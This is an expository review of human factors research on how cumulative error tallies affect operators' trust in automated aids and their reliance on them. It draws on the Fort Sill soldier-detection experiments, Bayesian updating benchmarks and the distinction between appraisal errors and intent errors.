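# Cumulative performance feedback and trust in automated aids over repeated trials

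## Automated aids, trust and the error tally

Cumulative performance feedback is a report, given at the end of a block of trials, of how many errors a person and an automated aid each made on the same cases. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used it to test whether people use an aid better once they know how good it is.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a typical procedure. A student views on a computer about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for about three quarters of a second. About half show one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest show only terrain. After each photograph, the student decides whether a soldier was there and rates their confidence. The computer then shows the answer of a "contrast detector", which the student understands to be a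 computer routine that scans the photograph for contrasts that suggest a human being. After the last photograph, some of the students learn how many errors they and the detector each made. They then choose whether their own answers or the detector's will count towards a small reward.

The student is the operator, the person who does the task and decides whether to rely on the aid. The contrast detector is the automated aid, a system that gives a judgement on the same case as the operator. The two numbers together are the error tally. This differs from trial-by-trial feedback, in which the operator learns after each photograph what the right answer was, or who had it.

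When a photograph shows a soldier, answering "present" is a hit and answering "absent" is a miss. When it shows empty terrain, "present" is a false alarm and "absent" is a correct rejection. The tally adds misses and false alarms together, which was reasonable at Fort Sill because the instructions described the two errors as equally serious.

### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust in an aid from reliance on it. Lee and See, in their review *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's judgement or handing the decision to it. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions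 lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator who believes that a detector is wrong about one time in ten trusts it accordingly and forms the intention to follow it, but may not act on that intention.

The tally is information about accuracy, the first link in this chain, so it can affect reliance only through the later links, where other factors intervene. Lee and See give several examples. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A heavy workload, or the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand, can also change reliance without changing trust.

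Studies appear to disagree about how closely people's reliance on automation follows their trust in it. Muir and Moray (1996) found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) calculated a weighted average of published correlations between people's ratings of trust and their measured dependence on automation. The average was only .15 (her discussion gives .13), which accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The individual correlations range from −.23 to .71, and the highest comes from a sample of six people in Muir and Moray's work.

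Patton's correlations compare people with one another, so they show whether operators who give higher trust ratings also rely more on the aid than other operators do. An operator's reliance could still rise and fall with their own trust from one session to the next. The comparison between people would largely miss this, since people use rating scales differently and bring different habits to the task. The weak average correlation is therefore a good reason not to treat a trust rating as a measure of reliance, or the reverse, but a much poorer reason to think that trust doesn't affect reliance.

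Calibration is the match between an operator's trust in an aid and the aid's actual accuracy. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. An operator who trusts a 70%-accurate aid about as much as a 95%-accurate one has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is appropriate for one of them.

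The corresponding errors of behaviour are misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 article gave the field these terms in their usual form, describe misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underutilization. They trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers did not consider how rare the target is. Suppose that 10 photographs in 1,000 contain a soldier, and that a detector finds all 10 but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty ones. It will sound about 60 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the detector is right that most of its alarms are false, but will also miss soldiers.

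Dzindolet and colleagues judge over-reliance and under-reliance against a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Misuse is relying on the aid when not relying on it would give better results. Disuse is not relying on the aid when relying on it would give better results, so an operator who ignores a bad aid makes no error.

### When relying on the aid is the better choice

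At the end of the photograph task, the operator must pick one set of answers, their own or the aid's, and a miss counts the same as a false alarm. Under the standard, the operator should therefore pick the aid if its expected accuracy is higher than their own. If the operator made 40 errors in 200 photographs and the aid made 20, they should pick the aid, as long as the next photographs are like the last ones.

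Each of the conditions matters. When the two errors differ in cost, accuracy is no longer enough, and the quantity to compare is the expected cost per photograph:

expected cost = (share of photographs with a soldier × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (share without × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

In an invented example, an automated aid and an operator each judge the same 200 photographs, half of which contain a soldier. The aid makes 20 errors (18 misses and 2 false alarms), and the operator makes 30 (5 misses and 25 false alarms). If both kinds of error are equally serious, the aid performs better. If a miss is five times as serious as a false alarm, the aid's weighted error total is 92 (18 × 5 + 2) and the operator's is 50 (5 × 5 + 25), so the operator would be right to refuse the aid even though it made fewer errors. A single error count for each party cannot show this because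 it combines misses and false alarms.

The other condition is that operators are forced to choose between the aid's answers and their own. Outside the laboratory, they can usually use the aid's answers for some cases and their own for others, which can be more accurate than using either alone. For example, an operator might feel sure about half the photographs and be right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, or 80% overall. If the aid is right 85% of the time on both halves, following it throughout gives 85% accuracy. Keeping the sure answers and using the aid's for the rest gives 90%. The gain comes entirely from the operator's sense of which answers are reliable. If the operator's confidence carried no information, this operator could do no better than follow the aid throughout.

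An operator and an aid together can do better than the aid alone, so handing over every decision is not always best, even to an aid that is more accurate than the operator. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work that found this kind of "synergy" between people and computers. They also cite a signal-detection analysis by Sorkin and Woods (1985), which showed that the best alarm threshold for an aid alone need not be the best for the aid and operator together. But people often fail to achieve this gain. Patton points to several studies in which people working with an aid scored at or below the aid's own accuracy because they overruled it when it was right. An operator who cites the possible gain as a reason for ignoring a better aid therefore needs some evidence that their own overrulings are good ones.

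### Trust set against self-confidence

The rule compares two accuracies, and there is evidence that operators make a similar comparison using their impressions instead of the real figures. John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic experiments in 1992 and 1994. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe the procedure, participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch whenever they liked. One subsystem failed periodically under both manual and automatic control. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the tasks manually.

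Lee and Moray proposed that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on how operators' trust in the automatic controllers compares with their self-confidence. Operators with low trust and high self-confidence tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to choose the automatic controllers. Lee (1992) tested this idea in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the doctoral thesis behind much of this work. He used a time-series model, in which present values depend partly on earlier ones, with trust, self-confidence and a standing bias for each individual as inputs. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults produced similar results.

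Those percentages are large for psychology, but the model also includes individual biases, so they do not measure what trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. Lee found that the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that some people arrived at the plant already inclined for or against it. The main relationship has still held up in other experiments. In Patton's first experiment, a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, and the relationship appeared again when participants had to detect hostile ships.

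Participants in the plant rarely changed their allocations within a session, even after a failure. This seems awkward for the account, because Lee's first experiment showed that trust did change after faults, with effects spread over several trials. Lee and See describe inertia in trust and reliance. The comparison between trust and self-confidence may also explain part of the result, since the operator's choice changes only when one crosses the other. If an operator rates trust in a controller at 8 and self-confidence at 5, a fault that lowers trust to 6 still leaves it above self-confidence.

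Dzindolet and colleagues build on this with the idea of perceived utility, which is how accurate operators think the aid is compared with themselves. On their account, operators will not use a more reliable aid more often until they perceive it as more reliable than manual work. This is why a tally reports both the aid's errors and the operator's own. Learning that the detector made 20 errors in 200 photographs is of little use to an operator who believes they made 10.

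Operators' self-confidence is an unreliable measure of their ability. Patton cites a study by Riley (1995) in which self-confidence influenced the use of automation but did not accurately reflect competence, and accuracy at the manual task did not correlate with use of automation. Lee and See describe a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs, yet the participants had more confidence in themselves.

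A tally also avoids a problem that the plant operators faced. They could see how well an automatic pump controller performed only while it was running. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a controller improves, because operators who have switched to manual control no longer see it work. A detection aid gives its verdict whether or not anyone follows it, so even an operator who ignored every verdict can learn from a tally how accurate they were.

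### Persistent and entrenched disuse

Operators make an appraisal error when they refuse a more accurate aid because they wrongly believe they are more accurate themselves. A tally of errors should be able to correct that belief. It is less useful against intent errors, in which operators know the aid is more accurate and refuse it anyway. Because both kinds of operator exist, some disuse is likely to persist despite almost any feedback.

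Persistent disuse is disuse that remains after feedback, whether or not the feedback reduced it. Entrenched disuse is disuse that is greater with the feedback than it would have been without it. The two are easy to confuse because the same rate of disuse after feedback is consistent with either. Suppose 60% of operators refuse a better aid after seeing the tally. If 80% would have refused it without the tally, the feedback reduced disuse substantially, though much of it remained. If 40% would have refused it without the tally, the feedback increased disuse.

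Only a comparison with a no-feedback group can separate the effect of the tally from the effect of experience with the aid. Both groups have to work through the same photographs with the same aid and face the same choice at the end, and the tally has to be assigned at random. Asking one group for their opinion of the aid before and after the block is not enough, because working through 200 photographs with the aid can change their opinion even without a tally.

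## How the tally changes beliefs about oneself and the aid

A tally can prevent appraisal errors only by changing perceived utility, the operator's comparison of the aid's accuracy with their own. Dzindolet and colleagues treat each estimate as partly real accuracy and partly error. An operator may therefore refuse a better aid because they underrate it, overrate themselves, or make smaller errors of both kinds.

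Some researchers define trust without considering the operator's own ability. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), for example, define it as the reliability that a person predicts for the system in a given situation. Dzindolet and colleagues reply that predicted reliability means little without a standard to compare it with.

They use this comparison to explain why people do not always rely more on a more reliable aid. In one of their experiments using the Fort Sill photographs, students saw the contrast detector's answer before giving their own, and knew that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They did not rely more on the better detectors. This fits the theory only if most students put their own accuracy below 60% or above 90%. A student who expected to be right 77% of the time should have relied much more on the 90% detector than on the 60% one. But seeing the detector's answer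 first may have led students to adopt it without comparing its accuracy with their own, so the experiment is a poor test of perceived utility.

### What operators expect before they start

The evidence that operators overrate themselves comes largely from outside automation research. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that operators will overestimate their accuracy at the manual task, based on studies in which people exaggerated their contribution to a group's work or expected to finish more tasks than they could. The prediction is plausible for photographs shown for three quarters of a second, since people tend to overestimate their performance more on difficult tasks than on easy ones.

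The team measured expectations of the aid directly. They told half the participants that they would see the contrast detector's answers to 200 photographs, and the other half that they would see a previous participant's. They warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, participants predicted 14.19 errors from the detector and 46.17 from the person, or about 93% and 77% correct, on a task where guessing would give about 50%.

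Dzindolet and colleagues call this expectation of near-perfect machines a "bias toward automation". It differs from automation bias, Mosier and Skitka's term for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information. The team notes that individuals differ in whether they hold this expectation, and earlier researchers had reported that people began with a low opinion of automation.

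Such high expectations make disuse harder to explain. If people expect 14 errors from a detector and 46 from another student, they would need a very high opinion of themselves to prefer their own answers. Yet when Dzindolet and colleagues ran soldier-detection experiments with the Fort Sill photographs, many students preferred their own answers, even after seeing a tally that favoured the detector. Either their opinion of the detector fell while they worked with it, or they based their choice on something other than expected accuracy.

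### How one tally can push both ways

Suppose the detector made 20 errors in 200 photographs and the operator made 40. The detector did worse than the forecast of about 14 errors but made half as many as the operator. Whether the tally raises or lowers the detector's perceived utility depends on how many errors the operator thought they had made. The table shows three invented operators, all of whom expected 14 errors from the detector. The detector's lead is how many fewer errors the operator thinks it makes than they do.

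| Operator's guess at their own errors | Detector's lead before the tally | Detector's lead after the tally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 20 |
| 30 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 | 36 | 20 |

The operator who guessed 10 errors should switch to the detector. The operator who guessed 50 should still choose the detector, but now thinks its advantage is smaller. An operator who accepts both numbers in the tally cannot rank themselves above the detector, because the tally shows that the detector did better.

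A tally like this can entrench disuse by changing beliefs only if the operator accepts the aid's number more readily than their own. For example, an operator who expects 18 errors from themselves and 14 from the detector would choose the detector. After seeing the tally, they raise their estimate for the detector to 20, but they blame their own 40 errors on tiredness and still expect 18 from themselves. They therefore switch from the detector, which was the correct choice, to their own answers. Feedback on the aid alone can lead to the same mistake.

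### How far beliefs should move

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, provides a benchmark. It needs two things from the operator: an initial estimate of accuracy, and the number of trials' worth of evidence which that estimate represents. The revised estimate is then:

revised accuracy = (initial accuracy × trials it is worth + correct answers in the tally) ÷ (trials it is worth + trials in the tally)

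Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update because a beta distribution describes the belief and a binomial distribution describes the count of correct answers. If the operator expects the detector to be right 93% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 50 trials, the belief is equivalent to 46.5 correct answers and 3.5 errors. The tally adds 180 correct answers and 20 errors, so the revised estimate is 226.5 ÷ 250, or 90.6%.

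The same calculation applies to the operator's belief about their own accuracy. If they began by thinking they were right 95% of the time, also with a strength of 50 trials, their 40 errors should reduce the estimate to 83%. They should go from rating themselves two percentage points above the detector to rating the detector more than seven points above themselves.

In this example, uneven updating does much more harm than slow updating. If the operator treated the tally's 200 photographs as though there were only 40, they would still correctly rank the detector first, with estimates of about 91.7% for the detector and 88.3% for themselves. They would have to treat the 200 as fewer than 10 to keep ranking themselves first. But if they revised only their estimate for the detector, they would think themselves more than four points better than it, and the tally would have strengthened their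 mistake.

The benchmark assumes that the photographs are alike, that the detector's accuracy is constant and that the operator believes the tally. An operator with an extremely firm prior belief about their own accuracy could also reject the tally's ranking without breaking Bayes' rule. In this case, their belief that they were right 95% of the time would have to carry as much weight as more than about 480 trials, over twice the length of the block.

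Bayes' rule also allows a strong reaction to a single error. When the operator expects 93% accuracy, one correct answer from the detector raises the estimate to only 93.1%, while one error lowers it to 91.2%. The error has about 13 times the effect because it was less expected. A perfect Bayesian would end the block at 90.6% regardless of the order of the 20 errors, and whether they learned of them one at a time or all together.

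### How far stated beliefs do move

Psychologists have long found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, which is called conservatism. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) shows that this shortfall can appear on average when many beliefs do not change and others change by about as much as they should.

The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer and chose whether to use it. They then learned whether the answer was right, but saw no tally, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with the same Bayesian formula. To estimate how firmly participants held their initial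 beliefs, they had asked them beforehand what they would think after a single correct or incorrect answer. Where those responses were unusable, they generally assumed that the initial belief carried as much weight as ten trials.

Of the 7,200 changes in stated belief, 67.3% were exactly zero and 76.4% were smaller than five points. The researchers also calculated a slope, where 1 means that beliefs moved as far as the benchmark on average. The slope was 0.494 across the trajectories they could classify and 0.949 among the reports that moved. The higher figure overstates how well participants updated their beliefs, because it excludes every occasion when they should have changed their minds and did not. Still, it shows that a slope of about a half does not necessarily mean that everyone moves about half as far as they should.

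An unchanged report does not prove that the belief is unchanged. People may round their answers, or may not bother to move a slider for a small change. Sometimes the report should stay the same. On a whole-number scale, for example, an operator whose estimate should rise from 93% to 93.1% after a correct answer would report 93 both times.

Some participants never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy, which were off by 29.5 points on average. Among participants who changed their estimate at least once, the average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points. Both groups saw outcomes that differed from their beliefs by almost the same amount, so the feedback gave the first group about as much reason to change their estimates.

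Biswas and colleagues also fitted models to each person's sequence of reports on each task. A model with no updating gave the best fit for 35.5% of the sequences they could classify, and a model with different learning rates for good and bad news about the AI gave the best fit for 26.1%. These classifications are rough, because in simulations the method correctly recovered the second model only 40% of the time. Because the asymmetry concerns the AI's successes and failures, it is not direct evidence that operators accept bad news about an aid while rejecting bad news about themselves.

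The researchers suggest cumulative summaries as one way to get people to revise their beliefs, but did not test them. A tally may help because it can justify a much larger revision than one outcome does. The operator in the Bayesian example should lower their estimate of themselves by 12 points, which is unlikely to disappear when people round. Their estimate of the detector should fall by only 2.4 points, and many people might leave it unchanged. Even then, the tally would correct the operator's overestimate of themselves, which was causing the disuse.

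Biswas and colleagues describe three ways feedback can fail: the stated belief does not change, it changes too little, or it changes but reliance does not. The operator from the earlier example began at 95% for themselves and 93% for the detector. Giving the same figures after the tally would be the first kind of failure. Saying 93% and 92% would be the second, because they would still rank themselves first. If they say 83% and 91% but keep their own answers anyway, that is the third, and more information about accuracy is unlikely to help. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish this knowing choice of the worse option from an appraisal error.

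Participants changed their reported beliefs on 30% of trials when they had used the AI and on 33% when they had not. The researchers did not model whether a change in belief affected the next decision, so the reanalysis cannot show how often beliefs change while reliance stays the same.

### Reliance that changes without trust

An experiment with 80 students at Tel Aviv University found that feedback could change how people used an alarm system without detectably changing their trust in it. The students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of vertical bars in pictures whether to pass a product or reject it as faulty. Half the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one, and the points served as tickets in a cash lottery.

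The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each of four groups. Two groups had a strong aid, whose advice was right 90% of the time, and two had a weak aid, whose advice was right 70% of the time. The aid displayed a green "Pass" or a red "Sort out" one second after each picture appeared. In one of the two groups with each aid, students learned after every decision whether they had been right, so this feedback too came trial by trial rather than as a tally.

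Working alone, all the students first practised for 60 trials and then completed another 60. They then practised with the aid for 80 trials before the main block of 200. Everyone received feedback during practice, so the groups differed only in whether it continued afterwards. The researchers asked the students to rate their confidence in their decisions and their trust in the aid from 1 to 5.

Performance was measured with d′, which measures how well someone separates faulty products from good ones, regardless of which kind of error they tend to make. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. The students averaged 1.79 alone, or about 81% correct if misses and false alarms are balanced. The strong aid had a d′ of 2.6 and the weak aid 1.05, so the students would have done well to follow the strong aid and ignore the weak one.

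| Result in the main block | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| d′ with the strong aid | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| d′ with the weak aid | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Confidence with the strong aid | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Confidence with the weak aid | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Students with the strong aid came close to the aid's own performance when they received feedback, but without it they did not perform significantly better than students had alone. The weak aid made students perform worse than they had alone, with or without feedback, because they followed some of its bad advice.

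The researchers conclude that feedback did not affect how students used the weak aid, but their analysis does not clearly support this. Feedback made students follow the aids' advice more overall, and there was no significant evidence that the increase was smaller for the weak aid. Feedback may have increased reliance on both aids, which would improve performance only when the aid was good.

Trust ratings averaged 3.33 for the strong aid and 2.25 for the weak one. Feedback had no significant effect on these ratings. The researchers' summary lists higher trust among the benefits of feedback, but their analysis of the ratings does not support this.

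Confidence rose with feedback, whereas it should have fallen if feedback worked by correcting students' inflated opinions of themselves. However, students were rating their confidence in decisions they had made with the aid's help. Those who had done well by following the strong aid had good reason to feel more confident in those decisions without thinking any better of their own eyesight. In the earlier block, which students completed alone, average confidence was 3.45 with feedback and 3.40 without. Practice with feedback may already have corrected any overconfidence in both groups.

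Students relied too little on the strong aid, but the experiment does not settle whether low trust or overconfidence was the cause. After practice, their trust in the aid averaged 3.35, close to their average confidence of 3.48 from the block they did alone, although the aid was much better than they were. Either cause could produce that match. The researchers came to doubt that comparing trust with self-confidence explained the students' behaviour at all. Students who trusted the aid more tended to follow the green cues more (a correlation of .31), but confidence did not predict reliance. Students with the weak aid followed it to some extent even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

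They suggest instead that people treat the aid as a teammate, giving its advice some weight while feeling that they should contribute too. They compare this with a 1997 study of human advice by Harvey and Fischer, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice that novices gave them, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they were offered. Treating the aid as a teammate would explain why students relied too little on a good aid and too much on a bad one.

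This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence against overconfidence is weak. The trust and confidence ratings come from different questions, so a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other. The researchers never asked students how many of the 200 decisions they or the aid would get right. The correlation between trust and reliance also combines students from both aid conditions, so it could arise simply because those with the strong aid trusted it more and followed it more.

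Patton found more support for the idea that people compare their trust in an aid with their self-confidence. In her third experiment, changes in the gap between the two influenced how much people used the automation, as did how demanding they found the work. Her participants chose when to use the automation, whereas the Tel Aviv students saw their aid's advice on every picture. Advice that is always visible can sway a decision even if the operator never chose to rely on it. In the soldier-detection task, participants finally chose between their own answers and the aid's, which is closer to the choice Patton studied.

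### Evidence that a tally has corrected an estimate

If an operator refused the aid because of a wrong estimate, a tally that corrects the estimate should increase reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues report that feedback on the detector's superior performance reduced disuse in the soldier-detection task, whether students received it after each trial, at the end of the block or both. This result is consistent with the feedback correcting students' estimates, but they could also have chosen the detector because they took the feedback as a hint from the experimenters.

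Researchers could separate these explanations by asking operators to predict how many errors they and the aid will make in the next 200 photographs. The question should be about future photographs because an operator can repeat "20 and 40" from the tally without believing that those figures will hold. Everyone would predict at the end of the block. A random half would then see the tally, and everyone would predict again before choosing whose answers to use.

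If the tally works by correcting operators' estimates of their own and the aid's errors, more operators in the group that sees it should come to expect fewer errors from the aid than from themselves. Reliance should also increase mainly among those who had wrongly expected to make fewer errors than the aid. Operators who already expected the aid to make fewer errors have no such mistake to correct, so if the tally increases their reliance just as much, it must be working in some other way.

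## Why operators refuse an aid they know is more accurate

Dzindolet and colleagues report that in the early soldier-detection experiments, 81% of students kept their own answers even after feedback showed that the contrast detector had done much better. They also describe a 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox and colleagues in which an automated aid made half as many errors as the students over 200 trials, but 67% of the students still ignored its decisions.

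Some of these students may have doubted the numbers or expected to do better next time. Others may have agreed that the aid was more accurate and refused it anyway.

### Appraisal errors and intent errors

In their 2002 chapter, Beck and colleagues traced misuse and disuse to three kinds of error. Besides appraisal errors, operators make recognition errors, when they don't realise they can choose between automation and manual work, and action errors, when they knowingly choose the option with the lower expected outcome. Later work renamed action errors "intent errors".

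Suppose a car has a parking assistant that parks better than its owner. An owner who doesn't know about the assistant makes a recognition error, and one who wrongly thinks they park better makes an appraisal error. An owner who admits the assistant is better but parks by hand out of pride makes an intent error. Intent errors can also lead to misuse, as when someone lets a bad assistant park the car to avoid the effort.

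Recognition errors can't explain the refusals in the soldier-detection task, because the experimenters ask every operator to choose between their own answers and the aid's. That leaves appraisal errors and intent errors, which a tally of mistakes should help to separate. Operators who see that they made 40 mistakes and the aid made 20 don't have to guess who did better. If they all believe the tally and expect the same pattern to continue, any remaining disuse must come from intent errors.

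This inference works by elimination, so it fails if operators read the tally without believing that its figures will hold.

### Adding scenario training to the tally

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007) applied this reasoning in *Automation Usage Decisions*. Their operators completed 200 training trials of a target-detection task. The researchers independently varied whether operators received feedback on performance and whether they received scenario training, which was aimed at intent errors. Among operators who received neither, 84% disused the aid, compared with 55% of those who received only feedback and 29% of those who received both.

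The drop in disuse from 84% to 55% is evidence against entrenched disuse in this task, at least on average. The feedback could still have driven some operators away from the aid. For example, disuse would fall by the same 29 points if the feedback led 35 of every 100 operators to rely on the aid and 6 to reject it.

Scenario training reduced disuse by a further 26 points, almost half of what remained after feedback. This is the best evidence that operators need something besides information about accuracy. If they had already learned everything relevant from the tally, and believed it, the training must have changed how they acted on what they knew.

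There are other ways to explain those 26 points. Scenario training may have led operators to take the tally more seriously, and so corrected appraisal errors that the feedback had left uncorrected. It may also have signaled, more or less openly, that the experimenters wanted them to use the machine. Giving the same training to operators who are more accurate than their aid would help test this. These operators should keep their own answers if the training teaches people to choose the better option, but their misuse of the aid should rise if it only encourages them to use machines.

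*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* discusses the hypothesis that operators compare their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves. This hypothesis explains disuse without appealing to intent errors. If it is right, anyone who refuses a better aid must still have more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid, whatever the tally showed.

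If operators choose by comparing their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves, the 55% who refused the aid after feedback would still expect to outperform it. If they are making intent errors, they would expect the aid to outperform them. Their refusal alone cannot show which account is correct, because they would keep their own answers in either case.

### Competing with the machine

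Pride may lead operators to commit intent errors. Hall Beck and colleagues studied this possibility in *Effects of Human–Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* (2009) and called it the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. On this account, operators see the machine as a rival, and letting it decide feels like conceding defeat.

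In one study, operators received information about errors and then chose whether to rely on a person or a machine. Some chose between themselves and the machine. Others chose between another person and the machine, so they had no performance of their own to defend. Operators who could choose themselves showed more disuse and less misuse of the machine than the other group.

The fall in misuse supports the competition account. If the first group had simply been more careless, they should have made more mistakes of both kinds. Instead, they favoured the human option whether or not it was better. This bias made them reject good machines more often, but it also made them less likely to rely on bad ones.

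However, operators who overrate themselves would produce this pattern too. Someone who blames their own 40 errors on tiredness may treat another person's 40 as a fair measure of skill. They would then favour themselves over the machine more strongly than they favour the other person over it, without feeling any rivalry.

The comparison also does not show that the rivalry is with machines in particular. Testing that would require another group who chose between their own answers and another person's. If operators refused a more accurate person as often as they refused a more accurate machine, the cause would be attachment to their own work rather than rivalry with machines. The reasons students gave in the earlier soldier-detection experiments suggest that this attachment can be at least as strong when the aid is human.

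### The reasons students gave

After students chose whose answers would count, Dzindolet and her co-workers asked them to justify the choice in writing. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they had not relied on the aid because they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. This sounds like an appraisal error, but "I trust myself more" can also mean "I would rather depend on myself".

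Other students cited an obligation to rely on themselves. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". Nine of the students with an automated aid (16.67%) gave this kind of reason, compared with 24 of those with a human aid (43.64%). Dzindolet and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant (χ² = 8.58, p < .01).

Understandably, students felt a stronger obligation to rely on their own performance when the aid was human. A student who collects a reward for another student's answers profits from that student's work, whereas nobody loses credit when the answers come from a contrast detector. But this fits poorly with an account based on rivalry with machines, because the wish to rely on one's own performance was more common when there was no machine to beat. Rivalry and fairness are different motives, though, and a student could feel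 one without the other.

Some students saw a tally showing that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors. Of these, 71% justified keeping their own answers by saying that relying on the aid would not earn them more. They were right, and rejecting an aid that would not improve results is not disuse. Any study that counts these students as disusers will overstate how much disuse there is.

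When the choice made no difference to their reward, students kept their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that self-reliance gave the students an illusion of control, a term from psychologist Ellen Langer's work on why people behave illogically to feel in control. That may be true, but the students' choice is weak evidence for it, because even a very slight preference is enough to decide between two options that pay the same. A student who kept their own answers might have given them up for an extra 50 cents.

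The 71% figure is more informative about whether students believed the tally. Students who said they would earn no more by switching had evidently read the two numbers, accepted them and considered what they meant for their reward. This counts against the idea that operators generally ignore or reject a tally. However, an operator can more easily accept having performed as well as a machine than having made twice as many errors.

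Students had to justify a choice they had already made, so they may have given the reason that sounded most respectable, such as fairness instead of pride. They also wrote freely instead of rating a list of possible reasons, so more students may have felt obligation than the 16.67% who mentioned it.

### What it costs to refuse

To call a refusal an intent error, researchers must show that the operator knew the aid was better and that refusing it was a mistake. In the soldier-detection experiments, whether refusing the aid was a mistake depends on what the students wanted.

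Students could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials. A student who made 40 errors in 200 photographs could expect about eight correct answers, worth $4.00. A detector that made 20 errors would average nine, worth $4.50. Refusing the detector therefore cost this student about 50 cents on average. That is very little to give up for a student who values earning the money themselves, so it is hard to call the refusal a mistake.

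By the standard of a rational decision maker, the student made an error if coupons were the only gain, but perhaps not if the satisfaction of having earned the reward also counts. Such a choice is much easier to call an error when it harms other people. A soldier who misses a target because he preferred his own judgement to a better detector may get somebody else killed, and his satisfaction in having relied on himself does not compensate for that.

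It would therefore help to know whether students still refuse the aid when more is at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in their experiments. Yet in their framework, people put more effort into a task when its outcome matters to them and so leave less of it to automation, which could increase disuse. On this basis they suggest that disuse may be a greater problem than misuse in combat, and they cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. Turning them off was an error only if the systems would have served the soldiers better than their own judgement.

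### Refusing an aid that makes no errors

*The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2015), a master's thesis supervised by Beck at Appalachian State University, is relevant to both the stakes and the kind of thinking behind intent errors. Participants made simulated firing decisions of the kind soldiers face in combat. Some worked alone, and others could take advice from a machine that made no errors. Correct decisions earned zero, three or six credit points, depending on the group.

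An operator using an ordinary aid can hope to spot the cases where it is wrong and overrule it only in those. If the aid never errs, overruling it can never help, so an operator who knows this and still departs from its advice cannot justify doing so on grounds of accuracy.

Cornelius analyzed these decisions using a common distinction in psychology between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Participants with the machine made fewer errors, and they responded faster when they made the right decision about whether to use it. Cornelius takes this as a sign that they relied on System 1 and simply followed the advice when they saw it. But when they made the wrong decision, they took longer than participants without the machine.

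This suggests that people did not reject the advice reflexively, since reflexive wrong decisions should have been quick. They may have spent the extra time weighing the machine's answer against what they thought they had seen, before relying on their own judgment. If so, telling operators to stop and think would be a poor remedy for intent errors, because operators who make these errors may already be thinking longer than those who decide correctly.

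Response times, however, are an indirect measure of thought. A participant may have been slow because the scene was confusing, because the advice contradicted a strong first impression, or because they had forgotten that the machine was always right. Only in the last case would the mistake be an appraisal error, and response times cannot distinguish that case from the other two.

The credit points had no statistically significant effect in any analysis. The results therefore support neither the prediction that larger rewards reduce disuse nor the view that they increase it. This was a weak test of both ideas, because six points may not have mattered much more to the participants than three or none.

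### How to tell the explanations apart

Operators' forecasts of their own and the aid's errors in the next block would provide the most direct evidence. Operators who expect the aid to make fewer errors but still keep their own answers are making an intent error, because they knowingly choose the less accurate option. This does not apply to operators who expect to make fewer errors than the aid, however clear the tally was. If 55 of 100 operators refuse the aid after feedback, and 20 of those 55 still expect to beat it, at most 35 are making intent errors.

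Some operators are likely to be in the first position and others in the second. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people with stronger beliefs in an AI's accuracy were substantially more likely to delegate decisions to it. The study used grammar, travel and visual tasks, like the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed. Its participants were also slow to revise their beliefs. Some apparent intent errors are therefore probably appraisal errors that the feedback did not correct.

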